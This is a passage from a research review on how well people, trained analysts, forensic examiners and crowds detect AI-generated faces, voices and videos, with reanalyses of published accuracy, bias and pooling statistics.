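In mixed pairs, people chose the AI face about 61% of the time, although it was correct only half the time. When both faces were real or both were AI, so this preference could not help, people remembered real faces better. They probably confused new AI faces with ones they had already seen, as Sulimani and colleagues suggest, which would be expected if AI faces are bunched together.

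The same participants showed no hyperrealism. They correctly classified 65% of both the real and the synthetic faces, perhaps because they had already seen the faces twice or because the synthetic ones came from a different generator. Ivory and colleagues also found no hyperrealism with Firefly faces. People judged 74% of the real faces to be real, but only 43% of the synthetic ones. They also rated the synthetic faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, whereas Miller and colleagues found the opposite.

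Hyperrealism also appears with generators newer than StyleGAN2. When Gray and colleagues tested StyleGAN3 faces, untrained people of ordinary ability scored below chance and called about 70% of the AI faces real. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) found strong hyperrealism when it compared ChatGPT-4o faces of several races with poor webcam photographs. The effect was stronger when the two faces in a pair matched in race and gender, which left the AI face's more polished look as the obvious difference. The matched and unmatched pairs used the same faces, so hyperrealism depends partly on what else the viewer sees.

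How real a voice sounds also depends on what listeners compare it with. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) found that listeners judged real voices less real alongside good clones than alongside cruder synthetic speech, but did not judge the clones more human than the real speakers. Hyperrealism does not extend to all images either. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, participants gave human-made pictures an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism and AI pictures 3.6.

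### Why cues expire

A cue helps viewers spot synthetic media only while it is more common in synthetic items than in real ones. Better generators are making garbled lettering rarer in AI images, while heavier compression is making it more common in photographs. As an invented example, suppose it appears in 40% of AI images and 2% of photographs. In an even mix of the two, 95% of the images a viewer flagged for garbled lettering would be synthetic. If the rate in AI images fell to 4%, that share would drop to 67%. If the rate in photographs then rose to 8%, the share would drop to 33%, and garbled lettering would be weak evidence that an image is real.

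Generators lose their flaws partly because of how developers train them. In a generative adversarial network such as StyleGAN2, one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Each successful detection pushes the first network to change, so any flaw the second can detect is likely to shrink. Users then discard the remaining failures and post the best results. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, lists cues that used to work for faces: distorted teeth, glasses that merged into the skin, badly attached ears and backgrounds that bled into hair. The psychologist Amy Dawel, who worked on the studies by Miller and colleagues and by Dunn and colleagues, now points to faces that are unusually symmetrical and well proportioned. That cue could also stop working. People found the Firefly faces more distinctive than real ones,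 which suggests that it already fails for some generators.

Cameras and apps add the old cues to real photographs. Phones suppress noise and sharpen edges, which can leave skin waxy and hair smeared. Compression blurs small lettering, and beauty filters smooth skin by removing pores and blemishes. Smooth skin was the only facial cue associated with higher accuracy in Ivory and colleagues' experiment. A viewer who always treats it as a sign of AI will catch more AI portraits but also reject real photographs of people who used a filter.

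### Whether surer viewers are more often right

Viewers can't easily tell that a cue has stopped working, because outside a test they seldom learn whether they were right. They might still have some warning if they felt less confident when they were wrong, but studies have found conflicting results on whether this happens.

| Study | Material | Accuracy | Confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
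| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85% | Surer people more accurate |
| Ivory and colleagues | Faces | 65% | Surer answers somewhat more often right |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Faces | 65% | No relation |
| Ivory and colleagues | Voices | 54% | Almost no relation |
| Miller and colleagues | White faces | 43% | Surer people made more errors on AI faces |

Kim and Kim found the clearest positive link between confidence and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.41 for people on phones and 0.27 for people on computers. Confidence also fell with age, which accounted statistically for part of the decline in accuracy among older participants. But they asked about confidence after the 20 portraits, so the answers may partly reflect how easy the test had felt. The results don't establish that someone who feels confident beforehand will do well.

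In Miller and colleagues' experiment, more confident people made more errors on AI faces (a correlation of 0.39) and fewer on real ones (−0.24). Both results would follow if confident people answered "human" more often. However, a separate measure of insight, which accounts for people who give high confidence ratings throughout, was negative for 59% of participants, meaning that they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Misleading cues could explain this, because the AI faces with the most "human" features would also be the ones people felt surest about.

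Sulimani and colleagues found no relation between confidence and accuracy. They report the correlation as −0.46, probably a misprint for −0.046, since their p-value of .740 fits only the weaker correlation.

Ivory and colleagues examined whether each person was more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. For faces, a person's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean that confidence did not distinguish between them. For voices the figure was 48%. People who were confident about faces were usually confident about voices too, but skill at one was almost unrelated to skill at the other. Much of the confidence people report may therefore be a general habit, and someone who is good at judging faces can feel just as sure about a voice with little reason.

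Viewers are sometimes underconfident rather than overconfident. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, which tested landscapes, architecture and interiors, people were right 63.7% of the time, and their confidence was lower than their accuracy for every generator except FLUX.1-dev. Confidence seems to be a reasonable guide to accuracy only where familiar cues still work, and viewers usually can't tell whether they do.

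### Real pictures taken for fake

On 12 July 2026 the office of US Senator Mitch McConnell released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, after weeks of rumours about his health. *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026), an article from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes the reaction. Some users said the picture was AI-generated, pointing to the blurred print on the newspaper in his hand. Others insisted it dated from his 2023 hospitalisation, and X's chatbot Grok repeated that claim.

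Blurred lettering was once a fair clue that an image was AI-generated. In this photograph, Matthew Stamm, who researches multimedia forensics at Drexel University, attributed the blur to resolution, distance, viewing angle and the compression that most cameras apply. He found no evidence of AI generation in the pixels, and neither did the forensics expert Hany Farid, whose team examined the faces, lighting and shading. The newspaper also matched that day's sports page of *The Washington Post*. The doubters were right that the lettering was blurred, but they misjudged how often this happens in genuine photographs. Many of them may also have already distrusted the senator's office.

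Software can make the same mistake. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Egypt in September 2026, a Cairo billboard welcomed him as president of the "Republic of China", the formal name associated with Taiwan. Some detection tools rated a photograph of it as likely fabricated. Annie Lab's *Cairo billboard to welcome Xi Jinping initially omitted ‘People’s’ from China’s name* traced the photograph to Khaled Desouki, a photographer for the news agency AFP. It also identified a separate video that showed the same wording, with a different temperature reading above the billboard. The organisers corrected the name within a day, so anyone who checked later would have seen a billboard that contradicted the photograph. Because the error was on the billboard itself, examining the photograph alone could not have settled whether it was real.

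### The liar's dividend

People can also exploit such doubts. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. A liar can gain this benefit without producing a deepfake, because people who know deepfakes exist are readier to call something synthetic.

The best evidence on how much politicians gain by dismissing real scandals as fake comes from *The Liar's Dividend*, for which Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal and then read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. When the scandal was presented as a written report, the false claim won the politician more support than staying silent or apologising did. The claim was largely ineffective against video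 evidence, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media.

The dividend was real, but it was smallest for video, the medium where people worry most about deepfakes. That may have changed since the experiments, because Sora 2 and Veo 3 have given viewers better reason to doubt a clip. Awareness of deepfakes does seem to make people somewhat more suspicious of real footage. Groh and colleagues' viewers doubted more real videos after seeing an obvious deepfake. But a viewer can briefly doubt a video without siding with an accused politician. Survey experiments also largely leave out the people who would publicly contest a false denial, as Stamm and Farid did when they contested the claims about the McConnell photograph within a day of its release.

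## What expertise and training change

The specialists who examined the McConnell photograph had software, the image file and years of practice, and it is hard to say which helped most. Studies of expertise usually look at one kind of advantage at a time. Super-recognizers have exceptional natural ability with faces but no special knowledge of fakes. Intelligence analysts and police officers handle evidence at work, often without examining the files themselves. In *A Ronin Without a Master*, a study of police views on digital evidence in England and Wales, officers describe receiving the contents of a phone on a USB stick and struggling to interpret them. Forensic examiners extract those contents and use tools and records to work out what a file is and where it came from.

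### People with exceptional face recognition

In their experiments, Gray and colleagues classed people as super-recognizers if they scored at least two standard deviations above the mean on three or more tests of face memory and matching. They compared 283 super-recognizers with 381 controls. All the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network from 2021, so the results may not apply to newer kinds of generator.

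Untrained super-recognizers caught 41% of the synthetic faces shown one at a time but couldn't reliably tell them from real ones (their sensitivity, d', was 0.02). The two control groups caught 30% and 31% and scored below chance, with a d' of about −0.5. All three groups leaned towards "real" to about the same degree, so the difference between them came from sensitivity. Gilbert describes the super-recognizers' advantage in the study by Dunn and colleagues as modest. Super-recognizers may have no advantage with deepfake videos. Gray and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Ramon, Vowels and Groh in which they were no more accurate than controls.

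Gray and colleagues then gave new participants about five minutes of training. Participants saw flaws pointed out in six synthetic faces, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then did ten practice trials with feedback and looked at the flaws again. Trained super-recognizers caught 64% of the synthetic faces (d' = 0.74) and trained controls caught 51% (d' = −0.07), so the training brought controls only up to chance.

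Training also removed both groups' bias towards answering "real" (c was about zero). The published averages imply that super-recognizers' false alarms stayed at roughly 37%, while controls' rose from about 46% to 51%. Some of the controls' extra hits therefore came from calling more faces synthetic.

The experiment with pairs of faces gives a cleaner measure, because such a shift in bias can't affect the score. Training increased the share of correct choices from 54% to 64% for super-recognizers and from 42% to 48% for controls. The super-recognizers' d' rose by 0.39 on pairs, compared with 0.71 on single faces. The smaller figure is probably the safer estimate, since the change in bias makes the d' values for single faces harder to compare.

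Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognizers use cues other than rendering flaws. A lesson on flaws such as odd teeth and hairlines helped super-recognizers and controls by a similar amount, but it should have helped super-recognizers less if they had already been spotting these flaws. The inference fits the finding by Dunn and colleagues that super-recognizers tend to call the more average faces AI. The evidence is indirect, though. Someone who is good at noticing visual details might already see a few flaws and still benefit more than most people from being told where to look.

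Trained participants also spent nearly twice as long on each single face as untrained ones, so part of the benefit could have come from looking more carefully. Response time was unrelated to sensitivity among the super-recognizers, which counts against this explanation, but was moderately related to it among trained controls.

### Telling skill from suspicion

Because a lesson that only made people warier would also raise their hit rate, researchers have to check whether false alarms rise too.

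In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested 237 Americans before training and after each of two sessions. One group studied flaws in accessories, skin and backgrounds. Another looked at sets of real faces, each followed by a synthetic face that combined some of their features. A third did both. Across the three groups, detection of synthetic faces rose from 52% to 71% after the first session, but accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59%.

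These figures show that people became both more suspicious and more skilled. Calculated from the overall rates, d' rose from about 0.4 to 0.8, while c fell from 0.15 to −0.17. If people had only become more suspicious, they would have had to reject about 56% of the real faces to catch 71% of the fakes, but they rejected 41%.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are. If 50 of 1,000 faces were synthetic, the trained participants would catch about ten more fakes than before training but wrongly reject about 46 more real people. Their overall accuracy would fall from 63% to 60%, although it rose in the test, where half the faces were synthetic.

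After a second session, detection of fakes stayed at 70% and accuracy on real faces fell to 57%. The drop in accuracy on real faces was clearest among people who had started with above-average scores and studied only flaws, falling from 76% to 62% and then to 54%. People in the other two groups who had also started above average were still at 70% and 72% after the second session. Chen and colleagues suggest that the flaws-only group became biased because its lessons contained no real faces, so its members never learned how often real photographs look odd. This was an exploratory comparison of small subgroups, but the explanation is plausible and would be easy to test.

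### Intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues trained 32 intelligence analysts who were employed by the US government in 2024 and might have to act on their judgments. Each analyst judged about 40 images, attended a 30-minute remote lesson and then judged about 40 more, giving 2,544 usable judgments. The images ranged from portraits to candid group scenes, and half were generated by Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly.

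The lesson covered five categories of flaw:

- anatomical, such as malformed hands or teeth
- stylistic, such as waxy skin or a cinematic look
- functional, such as objects that could not work or garbled lettering
- physical, such as inconsistent shadows or reflections
- sociocultural, such as a scene that doesn't fit its period or culture

The trainer showed the analysts 50 AI images and seven real ones. The real ones had compression marks and focus errors, to teach the analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is synthetic.

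Before the lesson, the analysts judged about 72% of the images correctly, by the paper's estimate. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection these images came from, so experience in intelligence work seems to have given the analysts no advantage.

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 points, with gains of 14 points on real images and 4 on AI images. Their regression table shows, however, that the 9 points measure how much more one group of analysts improved than the other. One group saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other saw them in the opposite order. Both groups had the same lesson, so the difference in improvement mostly shows that set A was easier than set B.

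Comparing trained and untrained analysts on the same set removes this problem. Accuracy was about 72% without training and 78% with it on set A, and 68% and 73% on set B. The average gain was about 5.5 points, with roughly 3 points on real images and 8 on AI images. Most of the gain therefore came from AI images, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

The paper's signal detection analysis is consistent with the smaller figure. d' rose by 0.36 and c fell by 0.12, a slight shift towards answering "AI-generated" that could be due to chance. If false alarms had fallen by 14 points while hits rose by only 4, c would have risen. The reported 40-point gain on portraits comes from the same kind of comparison between groups, and probably reflects which portraits happened to be in each set.

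The lesson still appears to have worked, and it didn't make the analysts reject more real photographs. The table compares the groups before and after training (for Chen and colleagues, after the first session). Most of the d' and c values, and the false alarm rates for Gray and colleagues, are estimates from published averages.

| Group | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognizers | 41% to 64% | 37% to 37% | 0.0 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.0 |
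| Gray and colleagues, controls | 31% to 51% | 46% to 51% | −0.5 to −0.1 | 0.3 to 0.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, all groups | 52% to 71% | 36% to 41% | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to −0.2 |
| Kamali and colleagues, analysts | 78% to 86% | 36% to 33% | 1.1 to 1.5 | −0.2 to −0.3 |

Even after training, the analysts mistook about a third of the real photographs for synthetic ones. If 5% of the images in a stream were synthetic, about 12% of the images they flagged would actually be synthetic, compared with 10% before training.

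It is hard to say how far the result generalises. The study had only 32 participants and no follow-up weeks later. Every analyst had the lesson, so part of the gain could have come from practice with the first 40 images. The images also date from 2024 or earlier. The share of the analysts' written comments that mentioned anatomy, such as fingers or hair, fell from 58% before the lesson to 44% afterwards, while more comments mentioned objects, lettering and texture. This wider range of cues might stay useful for longer than a habit of counting fingers, but newer generators make fewer errors of all these kinds.

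### Lessons that last

A training tool called DISCERN-AI does better on some of these points. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes tests on more than 600 people, with an untrained comparison group and a surprise test 20 days later. Tina Seabrooke, who co-led the work, says the training raised hit rates, reduced false alarms and moved people from below chance to above it. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier preprint by Seabrooke and two co-authors in which a large training effect lasted at least 20 days.

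DISCERN-AI's developers consider smooth skin an unhelpful clue and teach trainees to ignore it. But in an experiment by Ivory and colleagues, which used faces from Adobe Firefly, smooth skin was the only facial cue associated with higher accuracy. The right advice can evidently depend on which generator made the faces.

Amy Dawel and her colleagues also found that less than an hour of training raised people's accuracy at spotting AI faces by nearly 30 per cent and made them faster, according to *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, a news release from the University of Victoria in Canada. Researchers in a second country got the same improvement with new participants, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke. But the training used only StyleGAN faces, and Dawel says her team still has to find out whether it works on other AI faces.

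Written advice alone seems to do little. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg in which checklists without example images or feedback produced no significant improvement.

### What forensic examiners do

OJJDP's *Evaluating digital forensic expert witnesses*, a guide for US prosecutors, defines digital forensics as the collection, preservation and analysis of evidence from computer systems for possible use in court. Much of the work involves phones and hard drives. To judge whether a picture is authentic, examiners can combine several methods that don't depend on how real it looks.

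A file's history is often the easiest place to start. Photographs can carry metadata such as the time, the camera model and the editing software, and repeated saving leaves traces in the compression. Metadata can mislead because anyone can edit it. Many platforms also strip it from uploaded pictures, so missing metadata is weak evidence of a fake.

Examiners can also trace a picture to its source by looking for the earliest copy, the photographer or independent footage of the same scene. Fact-checkers settled the Cairo billboard case this way. Source tracing can give positive evidence that a photograph is real, which a search for flaws cannot.

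Viewers can also check an image's geometry. Shadows from a single lamp should all be consistent with one light position, and lines that are parallel in the world should converge at one point in the picture. Image generators don't calculate scenes from these rules, so they may break them in ways that casual viewers miss. But the test needs clear shadows or straight edges, and a lens that bends lines can make a real photograph look wrong.

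Automated detectors give examiners a score as further evidence, with the weaknesses described earlier. Kamali and colleagues cite a benchmark of material that circulated in 2024, on which leading open-source detectors had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.77. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. A careful examiner would give more weight to agreement between a detector and a traced source than to agreement between two detectors, which may make the same mistakes.

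### How often examiners are wrong

Digital forensics has no established error rate for the field as a whole. In 2022, the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services' *Results from a Black Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* presented this to defence lawyers as a possible ground for challenging such evidence in court. The study it discussed, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested examiners on a mock phone case and a mock hard drive case but did not try to establish an error rate.

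*Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022) still shows what kinds of mistakes examiners make. In the phone case, 77 examiners studied a copy of the data from a Samsung phone and answered 24 multiple-choice questions, any of which they could skip. On average they got 19 right, and nobody got all 24. Overall, 79% of the answers were right, 14% were wrong and 7% were skips.

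Accuracy depended heavily on the question. Of the 77 participants, 76 identified the city where a particular photograph was taken, which is encouraging for work on the origin of images. Only 19 identified the application linked to a deleted search term, although the reviewers had rated that question basic.

The skipped questions show whether examiners knew their limits. Twenty-four examiners skipped the question about when the phone's user had last opened a browser designed for anonymity, and only seven got it wrong. But only two skipped the question about how many Wi-Fi access points the phone had logged, and 48 got it wrong. Guttman and colleagues note that forensic tools can report different numbers of access points. An examiner who trusted the tool might have had no reason to doubt its count, but the study didn't record how people reached their answers.

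These scores can't be used as an error rate. Of the 394 people who registered for the phone test, only 77 returned results, and they may have been more capable or more motivated than the rest. They also had less at stake than in a real case and no colleague to review their answers. None of them had to decide whether a photograph or video was synthetic, so the test doesn't show how often examiners get that wrong.

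A separate NIST review concludes that digital investigation techniques are reliable when examiners use them appropriately, because they rest on established computer science. It adds that an examination may not find all the evidence, that recovered deleted files can include unrelated material, and that the meaning of a digital trace can change when software is updated. An examiner can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a tool's output even when the tool works correctly.

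### What case information does to examiners

Experts who examine the same file can also disagree about what is in it. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, from a mock case about leaked confidential information. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, the researchers counted how many of 11 selected traces, such as emails, documents and chats, each examiner found. No examiner found all 11, and about a quarter found four or fewer.

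The researchers also varied what the examiners knew about the suspect. One group learned that he had confessed, another that he had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, and a third was given information suggesting he was innocent. A control group got only the basic scenario. The group told about the wage dispute found the most traces, and the group given signs of his innocence found the fewest. The group told about the confession found about as many as the control group. Perhaps a hint of guilt encourages examiners to search harder, while a confession makes the search seem less necessary, but the study didn't test this.

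All 11 traces were in the file, so the examiners with a weak reason to suspect guilt did the most complete search. By this measure, the clearest harm was that examiners who expected innocence missed evidence. Counting real traces can't show whether suspicion also led examiners to see signs of guilt in harmless files.

Agreement was low even among examiners who had received the same information. The best group reached 0.51 on a scale where 0.80 counts as strong agreement and anything below 0.667 as inadequate. Small differences between the groups mean little because only 53 people were divided among the four groups, but such low agreement is harder to dismiss. The examiners had to work alone, according to Criminal Legal News' *New study reveals digital forensic examiners inclined biasability*. Review by a colleague might have caught some of the omissions.

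Written reports can hide this disagreement from someone who reads only one of them. Sunde and Franqueira describe a 2021 study by Sunde of reports that examiners had written about the same evidence file. The examiners tended to state their conclusions categorically and to discuss only one explanation.

Information from sources other than computers can also bias experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgments. This is stronger evidence of bias than a difference between two groups of people, because the examiners and the prints were the same both times.

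Keeping all background information from examiners would go too far, since some of it helps them interpret the evidence. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* uses a distinction from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Suppose E is what the examiner observes, and H and A are two competing explanations. Background information CI is task-relevant if it changes the probability of the observation under at least one of them:

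p(E|H, CI) ≠ p(E|H) or p(E|A, CI) ≠ p(E|A)

If an examiner is judging whether a photograph is fake, the fact that it passed through a messaging app is task-relevant, because the app's compression could explain blurred lettering. A suspect's confession to faking the photograph is not task-relevant, because it doesn't change how likely the blur would be in a real or a fake picture. It can only change how likely the examiner thinks a fake is before looking at the photograph.

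It would be reasonable for someone deciding the whole case to take the confession into account, but if the examiner does so and the court does it again, the confession is counted twice. Suppose that a picture is equally likely to be real or fake beforehand, that the marks in it are four times as likely if it is fake, and that a confession multiplies the odds of a fake by five. Together, the marks and the confession justify odds of 20 to 1 that the picture is fake. If the examiner has already included the confession and reports 20 to 1, a court that takes this as the result of the image analysis alone and adds the confession will arrive at 100 to 1.

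## What happens when many judgments are pooled

The digital forensic examiners in the mock case had to work alone, but ordinary viewers can pool their verdicts, and a platform has far more viewers than experts. How much pooling helps depends on how often each judge is right about a given item and how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### When a majority helps

Suppose 25 people vote on whether a photograph is real, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 13 of them are, and the binomial probability of this is about 85%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in the eighteenth century. If each person instead has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right about 31% of the time, and a larger crowd would be right even less often.

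| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 85% | 98% |
| 45% | 31% | 16% |

Judges who are right 60% of the time on average may therefore gain a lot from pooling or nothing at all. If every item is equally hard, a majority vote of 25 judges is right 85% of the time. But suppose half of the items are easy and each judge gets 75% of them right, while the other half are misleading and each judge gets only 45% right. The individual average is still 60%, but a majority vote of 25 judges gets only 65% of the items right, and a vote of 101 gets 58%, which is worse than one judge alone. As the crowd grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%, because the majority becomes more likely to be right on the easy items and wrong on the misleading ones.

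### The limit that shared errors set

People can also give ratings instead of votes, and then the natural way to pool them is to average. Let each judge's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors is nσ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

The first term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the second does not change. If ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/n, and adding judges can make it as small as desired. If ρ is 0.2, 25 judges bring the variance down to 0.232σ², about the same as four independent judges would. No crowd with that correlation, however large, can do better than five independent judges (in general, 1/ρ). Beyond a few dozen people, finding judges who make different mistakes helps more than adding judges. X's Community Notes tries to do this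 by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree.

Judges' errors become correlated in two ways. The same item can mislead people who have never been in contact, as a very typical-looking AI face does, or people can copy one another. Keeping judges apart prevents copying, but the same item can still mislead them.

### Separate votes on videos and voices

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of pooling judgments about deepfakes. Its deepfakes are now old, but its design is still useful. The researchers used 50 ten-second clips of unknown actors, half of them with faces altered by neural networks. They asked 304 recruited participants and more than 9,000 visitors to their website to rate clips on a slider, from certain that a clip was a deepfake to certain that it was not. They then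 compared the answers with those of a detector that had beaten 2,115 others in a contest.

| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Recruited participants, one at a time | 66% |
| Recruited participants, averaged | 76% |
| Website visitors, one at a time | 69% |
| Website visitors, averaged | 80% |
| Winning detector | 80% |

The sample of clips flattered the detector, which had scored only 65% on the contest's full set of 4,000 videos.

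Averaging judgments helped, but much less than it would have with independent errors. Roughly 100 recruited participants judged each clip, and the crowd was wrong on 12 of the 50 clips. If every clip had been equally hard, so that each person had a 66% chance of being right, a crowd of that size would almost never have been wrong.

Some of those mistakes came from the crowd's cut-off for calling a clip fake. Individually, recruited participants recognised 75% of the real clips but only 57% of the deepfakes, and averaging their judgments preserved this bias towards "real". The crowd was much better at ranking clips. When Groh and colleagues compared a deepfake with a real clip, the deepfake had the higher average suspicion 93.6% of the time. Under the usual signal detection assumptions, this corresponds to a d' of about 2.2, at which a crowd with a well-placed cut-off would get about 86% of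 the clips right rather than 76%. But placing the cut-off well requires a set of items whose true status is already known. In *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Hegeman and Trueblood (2024) consider the related idea of correcting individual judgments before averaging them.

These figures also give a rough estimate of ρ. The recruited participants' individual hit and false alarm rates imply a d' of about 0.85, so pooling multiplied d' by about 2.5, the same gain that six independent judges would produce. By the formula above, a crowd of 100 that performs like six independent judges has a ρ of about 0.15. The estimate mixes two kinds of measurement, so it indicates only the general size of ρ.

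Pooling had about the same effect on synthetic speech. Individual listeners in *Warning* judged a synthetic clip more likely to be fake than a real one about 74% of the time. When the researchers averaged the listeners' answers, this rose to 96%, a gain that averaging about seven independent listeners could have produced. Another group, who had first heard examples of synthetic speech, did slightly better individually (76%) but not after averaging (94%).

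Taking a majority vote can work much less well than averaging ratings. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026), paid participants in the United States watched 96 clips from two research collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC). Three quarters of the clips had altered sound, altered pictures or both. Ten people judged each clip separately, and the researchers took the majority verdict, counting a tie as "real".

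| Collection and judge | Altered clips missed | Real clips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Deepfake1M, individuals | 54.7% | 22.5% |
| AV-Deepfake1M, majority of ten | 72.2% | 8.3% |
| TMC, individuals | 36.7% | 22.5% |
| TMC, majority of ten | 44.4% | 8.3% |

The majority rejected fewer real clips than individuals did, but missed more altered ones. In the first collection, this follows from how voting works, because when fewer than half of viewers notice an alteration, a majority notices it even less often. Voting increased the bias individuals already had toward calling clips real. By a rough calculation, c, which measures this bias, rose from 0.4 to 1.0 in the first collection and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second. Since most of the clips were altered, overall accuracy fell from 53% to 44% in the first and from 67% to 65% in the second. Each collection had only 12 real clips, so 8.3% is a single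 clip and the estimates of c are imprecise.

A few misleading clips also made majority votes less accurate in the second collection. Individuals caught 63% of the altered clips. If all the clips had been equally hard, a majority of ten viewers would have caught about 71%, even with ties counted as "real". The actual majority caught only 56%, because most viewers missed the same clips.

Soprano and colleagues also tried giving more weight to people who had done well on the other clips. The weighted crowd missed fewer altered clips than the simple majority (64% and 33% in the two collections) but rejected more real ones (25% and 17%), and its accuracy did not differ reliably from the majority's in either collection. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid misses could get a similar trade-off more simply by sending a clip for checking when three or four of ten viewers doubt it.

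Viewers who agreed that a clip was altered often gave different or mistaken reasons. When only the sound of a TMC clip had been altered, viewers who flagged it blamed the sound alone 1.2% of the time and the picture alone 72.1%. A majority's correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that its members identified what was altered.

### Conflicting results on faces

The evidence on whether pooling judgments helps people detect AI faces seems contradictory. *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces* (Kramer and Cartledge, 2024) found that accuracy rose as the ratings of more people were combined. Dunn and colleagues combined the answers of eight people at a time and, according to PsyPost, found no improvement for ordinary participants but a significant one for super-recognizers.

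Dunn and colleagues' results are what one would expect from each group's individual accuracy. Working alone, the ordinary participants were right 50.7% of the time and the super-recognizers 57.3%. If errors were independent, all faces were equally hard and a coin settled ties, a vote among eight ordinary participants would be right 51.5% of the time and a vote among eight super-recognizers about 66%. The ordinary participants had almost no information to pool, so their result can't show whether pooling works for people who have some. Kramer and Cartledge's participants may have been more accurate individually, or the faces may have misled them less consistently.

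Pooling could even make judgments of some faces less accurate. The untrained controls tested by Gray and colleagues got about 42% of their answers right, which is below chance. If difficulty didn't vary among the real faces or among the synthetic ones, a majority vote of 25 such people would be right only about 34% of the time and would call nearly all the synthetic faces real.

Kramer and Cartledge also tested whether one person's repeated ratings could work like a crowd's. Participants took the test twice, and the researchers averaged each person's two ratings of the same face. This helped very little, presumably because someone who misjudges a face once usually misjudges it again. The formula predicts this result, since two ratings with highly correlated errors are hardly better than one.

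In a second experiment, participants gave a verdict, their confidence in it and an estimate of how many others would agree. Kramer and Cartledge used these answers to compare a simple majority, a vote weighted by confidence, and a method that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people give than the crowd expected. For example, if 40% of people call a face synthetic but the crowd expected only 25% to do so, the method picks "synthetic" even though most people said "real". This can work because someone who notices a subtle flaw may also realise that most others will miss it. The method did best of the three in larger crowds. The simple majority did best in small ones, probably because small crowds give too noisy a measure of the gap between the expected and the actual vote.

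### What happens when judges see another answer

Suppose people judge a photograph one after another in a public thread. Each forms an impression that has a 60% chance of being right and votes accordingly, unless one answer is already two votes ahead, in which case they vote for that answer. This rule is sensible for each person, since a two-vote lead is stronger evidence than a single impression. But the first answer to lead by two then gets every later vote. The right answer reaches that lead first with a probability of 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. In the other 31% of cases, nearly everyone in a long thread gives the wrong answer, and more participants can't correct it. If 25 of the same people had voted without seeing each other's answers, their majority would have been right 85% of the time.

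A reader who sees 50 matching comments on a photograph may think that 50 people have examined it, when only the first few verdicts carried any information. Counting the rest as separate evidence overstates the support for the verdict. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) cite several studies, going back to 2011, on how social influence leads to herding and premature agreement.

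The deepfake experiment by Groh and colleagues measured how a detector's estimate influences people's judgments. Participants first judged a clip, then saw the detector's estimate of the probability that it was a deepfake and could revise their answer. Because the same person judged the same clip before and after seeing the estimate, the change in their answer shows the estimate's effect.

The detector's estimate raised the recruited participants' overall accuracy from 66% to 73%. Participants became about 10% more accurate on the 40 clips that the detector classified correctly. On the other ten, where the detector was wrong or inconclusive, they became about 3% less accurate on average, and the estimate misled them on eight. Accuracy fell most, by 18%, on a very blurry deepfake that the detector gave a 28% probability of being fake.

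The researchers also showed deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which they left out of these averages. The detector gave these videos only a 2% and 8% probability, respectively, of being deepfakes. After participants saw these predictions, the share who recognised the Kim video as a deepfake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share for the Putin video fell from 70% to 55%. A majority vote of 25 people drawn from the first set of answers would have caught the Kim video about 73% of the time, compared with about 5% for the revised answers. Some participants who switched to the detector's confident wrong answer may have had better evidence for their original one, since they could have considered whether Kim would speak English or say such things, while the detector analysed only faces.

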